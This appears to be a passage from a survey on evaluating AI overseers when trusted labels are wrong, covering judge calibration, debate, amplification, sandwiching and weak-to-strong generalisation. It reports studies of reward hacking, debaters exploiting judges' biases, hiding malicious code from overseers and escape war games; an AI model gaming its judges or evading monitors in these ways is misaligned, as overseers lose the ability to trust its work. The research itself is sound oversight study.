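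Another way to reduce the number of trusted labels needed is to limit the judge's error rates in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within bounds calculated from the trusted answers. A small trusted set therefore gives wide bounds. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with older methods, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. With separate bounds for different levels of the judge's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%.

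Assuming slightly wrong values for the overseer's error rates biases the estimated failure rate, and more data doesn't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that using fixed values can still be worthwhile when there are few labels, because the estimate varies less. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. At a failure rate of 10%, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate.

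### When the trusted answers are wrong

All these corrections assume that the trusted answers are right. Suppose a model really fails 15% of the time, but a third of its failures are of a kind that both the human checkers and the judge accept. The judge flags 80% of the other failures and 10% of the good answers, or 16.5% of all answers. The checkers report a failure rate of 10%.

Prediction-powered inference then subtracts 6.5 points from 16.5%, which gives 10%. The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 10%, because the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 9.4% when measured against the checkers' labels.

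More labels from the same checkers only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 500 labels and no judge, the 95% interval runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%, which already excludes the true rate. With 5,000 labels, it narrows to between 9.2% and 10.8%.

A better judge wouldn't help either. If it flagged every hidden failure, its flag rate would rise to 21.5%, but the checkers would count the extra flags as false alarms, so both formulas would still return 10%.

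Choi and colleagues give a correction for human error. If people catch a share s_H of the failures and wrongly reject a share f_H of the good answers, they report a failure rate of r = s_H θ + f_H(1 − θ). The true rate is therefore

θ = (r − f_H) / (s_H − f_H).

In the example, the human checkers catch two thirds of the failures and raise no false alarms, so the formula gives 0.10/0.667, or 15%. But the developer can learn that catch rate only from someone who has found the failures they missed. If the experts who assess the checkers overlook the same failures, they will conclude that the checkers catch everything, and the formula will give 10% again.

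Correcting the judge's own error rates also requires people and the judge to be conditionally independent. The share of answers that both reject is then

s_H s θ + f_H f (1 − θ),

and the share that only the judge rejects is

(1 − s_H) s θ + (1 − f_H) f (1 − θ).

If the human error rates and θ are known, these two equations determine s and f. In the example, people and the judge reject the same 8% of the answers, and the judge alone rejects another 8.5%. The equations give the judge a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5.3%. The true rates are 53% and 10%. The estimates are wrong because the judge misses every failure that people miss.

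This error carries over when the developer uses the judge on another model. Suppose a second model fails 30% of the time, again with a third of its failures hidden. The judge flags 23% of its answers, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the wrong rates gives an estimated failure rate of only 24%.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

People often save effort by rechecking only the items on which a judge and the existing label differ. Medical researchers have used the same shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to compare a new test with an imperfect older one. They apply a third, more accurate test to the samples on which the first two disagree, and assume the results are correct where the two agree. This can only raise the new test's measured accuracy. Before the recheck, every disagreement was counted as the new test's error. Afterwards, some no longer are, while any mistake that both tests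 make is still counted as a success.

The earlier example, with two judges and 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabelled, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer who never errs rechecks every item where a judge disagrees with the label.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Items to recheck | 140 | 37 |
| Wrong labels found | 95 | 10 |
| Wrong labels left | 5 | 90 |
| Accuracy measured after the recheck | 95.5% | 97.3% |
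| True accuracy | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Judge B still looks better than judge A, although the reviewer made no mistakes. The 90 label errors that B shares stay in the dataset, so B's matching verdicts count as correct. The dataset also looks clean to someone who uses only B, because the recheck finds just 10 errors in 1,000 labels. Rechecking both judges' disagreements with the labels would reveal B's errors, but only because A doesn't share them.

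### Auditing the agreements

Choi and colleagues give bounds on what a partial check establishes by itself. The recheck of B's 37 disagreements found 10 wrong labels and left 963 unchecked, so the number that were originally wrong could be anywhere from 10 to 973. A random audit of the labels B agreed with can estimate how many of those 963 are wrong.

Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of the 963 agreements at random and finds 9 wrong labels. Nine per cent of 963 is about 87, and adding the 10 found earlier gives an estimate of 97 wrong labels in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 168. That is enough to show that B agrees with far more wrong labels than it flags.

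An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share x of the agreed labels is wrong, the probability that n random checks all miss the errors is about (1 − x)ⁿ, which is 5% when x is about 3/n. A clean audit of 100 items is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a clean audit of 300 with up to about 1%. For judge A's 860 agreed items, those limits are about 26 and 9 wrong labels, compared with the true number of 5.

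Such audits are tedious when errors are rare, and only one in 172 of the labels that A accepts is wrong. The auditor must also be able to recognise the errors. In the example with a 15% failure rate, the original checkers would find none of the hidden failures, however many answers they audited.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test an overseer without relying on anyone's opinion by putting an error into a correct answer and seeing whether the overseer finds it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for testing whether overseers can find mistakes in long solutions. In three, versions of GPT-4 wrote errors into correct solutions. Experts then rewrote most of the flawed science solutions to make the errors subtler, and test cases confirmed that each altered program had a bug. The other two datasets contain models' own mistakes, so their labels depend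 on expert opinion.

The medical dataset shows how uncertain such opinions can be. A model answered 319 exam questions, and two clinicians reviewed each one for a median of 29 minutes. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they reported results only for the other 222. Excluding the 97 removes many doubtful answers but leaves any error that the key shares with one of the clinicians. For the last 170 questions, the clinicians knew that the model did poorly on questions like these, and one clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%.

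Planted errors avoid these problems, but they may differ from natural ones. A judge might recognise patterns typical of the model that inserted them, and people can only plant kinds of error they know about. In the example with a 15% failure rate, planting only familiar kinds of failure would give an estimated detection rate of 80% instead of 53%. A planted error also doesn't show that the rest of the solution is sound, or even that the final answer is wrong. In one dataset, four of the altered solutions still reached the right answer.

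A reviewer can know that an error is present without knowing how serious it is. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real programming sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures in 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10. The reference ratings came from several other rounds of review by language models, which were told what the first model had inserted.

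Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this circularity its most important caveat, because a judge scores well by agreeing with the reference models. Its staff adjusted the reference process until it matched their intuitions in 99 of 100 cases. The ratings of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.93 with each other, while no judge's correlation with the reference exceeded 0.90. Either a bias shared by the two Claude models or random errors in the reference would produce this pattern.

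### Tests, proofs and later outcomes

Running a program can reveal failures that people miss when they read it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, asked two teams of engineers at Meta to review code changes written by an AI agent, without showing them the results of hidden tests. The engineers called the code correct in 54% of their ratings of the 36 changes that had failed the tests, and could not decide in another 36%. A judge calibrated on their opinions would have learned to accept most of these failures.

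OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks found that tests can be wrong too, so some of the changes that Meta's engineers called correct may in fact have been correct.

A computer-checked proof is more reliable, because the checker verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. But people must still decide whether the formal statement means what they intended, and most questions have no formal version. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a claim is false.

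Later events can provide labels with little effort. Shahidi and colleagues calibrated a judge to predict whether engineers would eventually merge or abandon a code change. But engineers abandon changes for many reasons. Reviewers' comments gave a reason for 57 abandoned changes, and mentioned a problem visible in the code for only 27 of them. Others were duplicates, replaced by newer work, or closed for inactivity by a cleanup program.

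Shahidi and colleagues use a second language model, the "teacher", to remove misleading labels. The teacher is given everything the judge is given, plus the outcome, and discards any label it can't explain. When they tested it by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, the teacher reduced the share of wrong labels to 20%. However, it kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that they had relabelled as merged.

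The teacher can also discard correct labels. When it reviewed changes with hidden tests, it rejected the labels of 12 of the 13 failures because the code looked fine. Shahidi and colleagues consider this useful, since a team can learn from it that the judge needs more information and not a better prompt. But a developer who trains only on the remaining labels loses the evidence of failures that neither the judge nor the teacher can see.

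Outcomes stop being independent evidence once the judge influences them. If a warning from the judge leads engineers to abandon a change, their decision appears to confirm the warning. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of their 43 evaluation changes dated from before the team saw the judge's verdicts. The recalibrated judge's improvement was no smaller on those 36.

Outcome labels also go out of date. Recalibration raised the judge's score on 17 recent changes from 0.16 to 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, it lowered the score from 0.50 to −0.02. These samples are tiny, but the direction is plausible, since different versions of an agent make different mistakes.

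### Questions narrow enough to answer

When no test or outcome is available, experts may still be able to answer part of a question reliably. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial answers to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

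For each question, they choose one of the K options at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is correct. If the expert rejects it, the option is a random one of the K − 1 wrong answers. A model that gets the question wrong therefore picks the rejected option with probability 1/(K − 1). If the model avoids the rejected option on a share q of these questions, its accuracy is

A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q).

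With four options, a model that picks the rejected option on 10% of the questions must be wrong on about 30%, so we can estimate its accuracy at about 70% without knowing the right answers.

Rejecting one option provides less information than naming the correct one. Yin and colleagues calculate that, for a model with accuracy A on questions with K options, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections. For a model that is 70% accurate, this is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten.

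The choice of expert must be random. If a hospital sent each case to the most relevant specialist, the rejected options would tend to be the most tempting wrong answers. The model would pick them more often than the formula assumes, so its estimated accuracy would be too low.

The experts must also be reliable within their own fields. Suppose there are four options and each expert wrongly rejects their own option 10% of the time when it is correct. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model with 70% accuracy would appear to have about 64%. Experts answering narrow questions can also miss mistakes that involve more than one field. If a treatment is safe for patients with heart disease and for patients with kidney disease but dangerous for patients with both, each specialist may approve it.

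## Do debate and task decomposition remove the need for correct labels?

Experts can answer narrow questions only if someone works out which questions to ask. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let supervisors evaluate systems more capable than themselves, and most use AI to work out those questions. Two AI systems may debate an answer, or an assistant may divide a task into parts or point out flaws in a result. A person or a weaker model still gives the verdict, so these methods aim to improve the judgement behind the label.

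### Following one label through a debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge. In this zero-sum game, each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

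Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question that would take too long to answer directly. In a small version, a model answers that there are 25 primes from 1 to 100. The existing label is 26, so this answer is marked wrong. Alice defends the model's answer and Bob defends the label. Alice splits the range in two and gives a count for each half. Bob must say which half she has miscounted, and she then splits that half again.

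| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The dispute is now about a single number. Alice points out that 91 = 7 × 13, the judge does the multiplication, and Bob loses. The judge never had to count the primes. Even a debate about the first million numbers would need only about 20 splits.

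Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe this power. A judge who can only do quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If the debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games. In their one experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

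Now suppose the key gives 26 because its author counted 1 as a prime. The debaters end up disagreeing about whether 1 is a prime, which multiplication can't settle. By the modern definition it is not, but a judge who learned the same convention as the key's author will side with Bob. If this judge's verdicts are the reward in training, both debaters will learn to count 1 as a prime.

Being right about most of the small claims is also not enough for the judge. Suppose a judge who relies on memory classifies 99 of the 100 numbers correctly but believes that 91 is prime and won't change that belief. Bob chooses which half to dispute, so he can lead every debate about the total to 91. High average accuracy doesn't protect the judge, because a dishonest debater looks for the judge's worst mistake.

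Later theory has mostly dealt with the debaters' limits, and this work doesn't help a judge who is wrong about the final claim. In the original scheme, the honest side might need an impossibly long calculation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that keep this calculation manageable, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, as progress on this problem.

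### Assistants, subquestions and critiques

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which builds up the judge's abilities in stages. A user first trains a simple assistant by rating its work. The assistant then helps the user rate a more capable system, which can help with the next one. For example, someone training a system to write novels can't read every draft, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters.

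This works only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it and the list of checks is complete. The system may do anything with an aspect of the novel that nobody checks. The paper leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes lead to larger ones at the next stage. Even small error rates add up. If a verdict depends on 20 checks that are each right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all 20 are right 82% of the time. With 100 checks, the figure is 37%.

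*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier questions into an answer to a harder one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step as a person answering a question with a model's help. For example, to count the primes up to 100, the person could ask the model how many there are from 1 to 50 and from 51 to 100, then add the two counts. The model then learns to imitate the resulting answers, and the person uses the improved model to answer harder questions.

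Amplification doesn't need an answer key because its training signal comes from the combined answers, so no outside source corrects a mistake in the first small answers. If the person tells the model that 1 is a prime, every later total that includes 1 will be too high.

AI-written critiques are a simpler form of help, in which a model lists flaws in an answer for the judge to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and program code. The critics also invented flaws, so the judge had to tell the real ones from the imaginary ones. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

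### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of early debate experiments as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. A 2023 study found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges under these conditions. But when a study led by Zachary Kenton that year gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from the passages the debaters quoted rather than from better checking.

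Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

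The debate figures correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. An improvement that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges started below 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a better final result of 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added almost nothing.

A skilled debater can also win for the wrong reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The story's author had fixed the correct answer. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit the reader's first impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95%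 interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The rewriting helped whichever side received it, whether or not that side was correct. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Requiring debaters to be truthful would not fully solve the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can present true evidence in a way that steers the judge's interpretation of it.

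### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers then instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones, so debate seems to have strengthened whatever the model already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose, but only from 4% to 20%.

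Discussion among AI judges helped only when the panel mixed different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares results with and without the critic. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

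| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

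Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before using debate, whether the critic beats the judge. But this check needs problems with known answers, so it has the same weakness as choosing a judge by its agreement with labels.

Debate can also provide the reward when developers train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the reward was the judge's verdict alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers then added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

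The model's highest accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when it trained directly on the answer key. The gain is small, but the greater stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early runs, the critic won almost every time with long critiques that swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for good explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the model's accuracy improved, but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

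### Larger gaps in capability

The purpose of scalable oversight is to supervise systems that are much more capable than the supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how performance changes with this gap. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. An overseer with rating E₁ beats an opponent with rating E₂ with probability

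P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses.

In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, attackers gained more from extra capability than overseers did. Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the outcome of a chain of checks, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model checks the next, and every check has to succeed.

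| Game | Estimated success across a gap of 400 points in general capability |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden killer among the players) | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| War game (stopping an AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but this is barely better than having no oversight, because a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates. Random players almost never win the other games. The apparent advantage of better judges is also uncertain, because the questions didn't get harder as the judges improved, so a more capable judge may have known more of the answers.

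### Non-experts tested against experts

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise that objection to the debate result and find a similar problem in an earlier experiment with people. The earlier experiment used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, then test whether working with a model brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone.

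Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that study. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who reached a wrong answer had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

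This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right about 70% of the questions overall, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. Together they will be right 79% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, and there was no such pattern for questions about a text.

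In the first of two new experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time before talking to a language model and 71% afterwards, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. The arguments made no significant difference overall but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

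The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%.

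After participants did their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. They argue that even a judge who only guesses what a capable model would answer may be biased in the same way. A reviewer who sees an existing label before checking the item could also have this bias.

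In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The experts they consulted thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to help, so better questions might have produced a better result.

### A second circle

Nearly all these experiments score an oversight method by how often the judge's final answer matches an answer key. If the key is wrong, this is circular in the same way as calibrating a judge against wrong labels. In the debate about primes, a judge who accepts Alice's count of 25 has found a mistake in the key, but an experimenter who trusts the key would mark the judge wrong. In studies that assign each debater a side, the experimenter would also have assigned Bob the key's wrong answer and counted his wins as wins for the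 truth.

Researchers try to avoid this by choosing tasks with dependable answers. Elasky and colleagues used programs they could run and puzzles with a single solution, after finding that most other benchmarks were too easy or unreliably labelled. But people need scalable oversight most for questions without such answers.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) raise a different objection to measuring the judge's accuracy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well even though it involves no oversight.

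They propose measuring how much a method rewards a model for telling the truth. The model argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the score is

ln p(true) − ln p(false),

where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model is defending. If the judge believes the true answer with probability 0.8 and the false one with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge is certain in both runs. In a small test on school mathematics, debate scored highest, and consultancy did worse than a judge with no help.

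This measure still depends on knowing which answer is true. Where the answer key is wrong, the two terms swap, so a method that favours the truth loses points. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods may do well in such tests only because the tests cover subjects with known answers.

Sandwiching has the same limitation, except that the reference answers come from experts instead of an answer key. It can show whether a method helps non-experts find mistakes they would otherwise miss, and their position is realistic because they never see the experts' answers. But non-experts lose points when they catch a flaw that the experts overlooked. And once a model is more capable than every expert, nobody can provide the reference answers.

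### Parts that still need judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that existing methods may not work for some of the tasks that matter most. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe, and someone combines their findings into an overall assessment. Debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification all assume that a person can judge each part of such a task correctly. But one part might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is to a much larger one. Experts could disagree about that, and misjudging it could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

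Combining the parts is a separate problem. The counts in the debate about primes can be added together, but evidence about safety is harder to combine because studies often share assumptions, methods and, if AI agents carry them out, an underlying model. Ten studies that all depend on one doubtful assumption may provide little more evidence than one. A reviewer could therefore assess every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

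Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol handles such correlated evidence satisfactorily. The statistical methods for panels aren't an easy substitute, because they estimate how judges' errors are related from verdicts on hundreds or thousands of items, and ten studies of one system provide no comparable record. The relationships between the studies' errors can also change suddenly, for example if a new model learns to do something that many of the studies assumed was impossible.

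Bowkis and colleagues also give the main argument for decomposition, which is that it is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, even if those judgements are still fallible. They consider it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research. They suggest testing it on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, or on finished research whose results the AI has not seen.

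The parts may have to be much easier to judge than the whole, however. Suppose people judge a whole argument correctly 70% of the time and each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes on the steps. With five steps, they will judge all of them correctly 77% of the time, so dividing the argument helps. With ten, this falls to 60%, which is worse than judging the argument as a whole. Debate avoids this build-up of errors because the judge rules on only one step, but a dishonest debater can choose the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. Dividing the argument also doesn't correct a mistake that people make about its smallest part. For example, a judge who thinks 1 is a prime will be wrong about that number however many times the debaters split the range.

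## Can a strong model learn the truth from flawed labels?

Scalable oversight tries to improve the labels, while another line of research tests whether a capable model can learn something better from the labels as they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found that it often can. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The larger model, called the student, usually became more accurate than the small model that supervised it. The small model stands in for people, and the student for a future system more capable than they are.

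Burns and colleagues think this works because a large model has already learned much about the task from its original training text, so the labels mainly have to show which task is meant. If so, a developer could train an overseer on flawed labels and still get one that catches errors in those labels.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

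where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, labelled photographs for a newer vision model. The newer model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the correct ones, so it recovered 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%, of the gap. A smaller student recovered about 58% but was right on only 60.7% of the images, because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

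Calculating this measure requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. The "correct" labels in the AlexNet experiment come from the ImageNet validation set, which contains many wrong labels.

If the key contains errors, a student that repeats them can score higher on this measure than one that is always right. Suppose a tenth of the key is systematically wrong, the supervisor matches 70% of the key, and a student trained on the key matches all of it. A student that was always right would match 90% of the key, recovering only 20 of the 30 percentage points in the gap, or 67%. A student that had also learned the key's errors could recover 100%.

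### Letting the student overrule a label

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered from nearly zero, with the weakest supervisors, to over 40%. The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, is the closest of the three to an overseer's job. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

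Burns and colleagues got better results on the language tasks by adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdict. In effect, it replaces the label with the target

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict,

where the student's verdict is its own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 10% chance of being right, but the student's own verdict is "right". The target is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so training pushes the student towards "right" in spite of the label. At α = 0.75 the supervisor can never outweigh the student's verdict, and its labels matter mostly through what the student learned from them earlier.

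With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse. It also can't correct an error that the student shares with the labels, because the student's own prediction then matches the wrong label.

The rounding also assumes that half the items in each batch are positive, because Burns and colleagues set the cut-off to produce that split. This suited their balanced datasets, but someone looking for the 2% of labels that are wrong would need a different cut-off, and would have to know roughly how common the errors are to choose it.

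### Why random errors wash out

A student can't predict a random labelling error from the item, so the best it can do is learn the more common label for each kind of item it can recognise. If annotators mislabel a random 5% of decimal answers, the more common label is still the correct one. If they reject 80% of correct fractions, the more common label is wrong, and the student learns to reject correct fractions.

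Suppose that 1,000 answers consist of 900 decimals and 100 correct fractions, with those error rates.

| | Labels | Student, after enough training data |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 900 decimals | 855 | 900 |
| Right on 100 correct fractions | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The student is more accurate than its labels and has closed 20% of the gap between their accuracy and perfect accuracy. But it now makes more of the errors that matter in an overseer, because it rejects every correct fraction. A gain in overall accuracy can therefore hide a systematic error that training has made more consistent.

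Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in an experiment on science questions. They trained simple classifiers on one language model's internal activations, to serve as supervisors and students. The supervisors used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly, and it was barely more accurate than they were. The researchers then made a second set of labels by flipping correct labels at random, with the same overall accuracy as the supervisors' labels. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third test, they added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's original mistakes, so it recovered only to about that supervisor's accuracy.

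A student could learn most of a real supervisor's errors, because a model's label depends on the item. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Students do better in practice partly because training ends before that happens. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of at the end raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit their errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews other theories, in which the student does better because of its greater capacity or stronger regularisation, meaning limits on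 how closely it can fit its labels.

In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors. Surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer errors, and the confidence loss reduced the number further.

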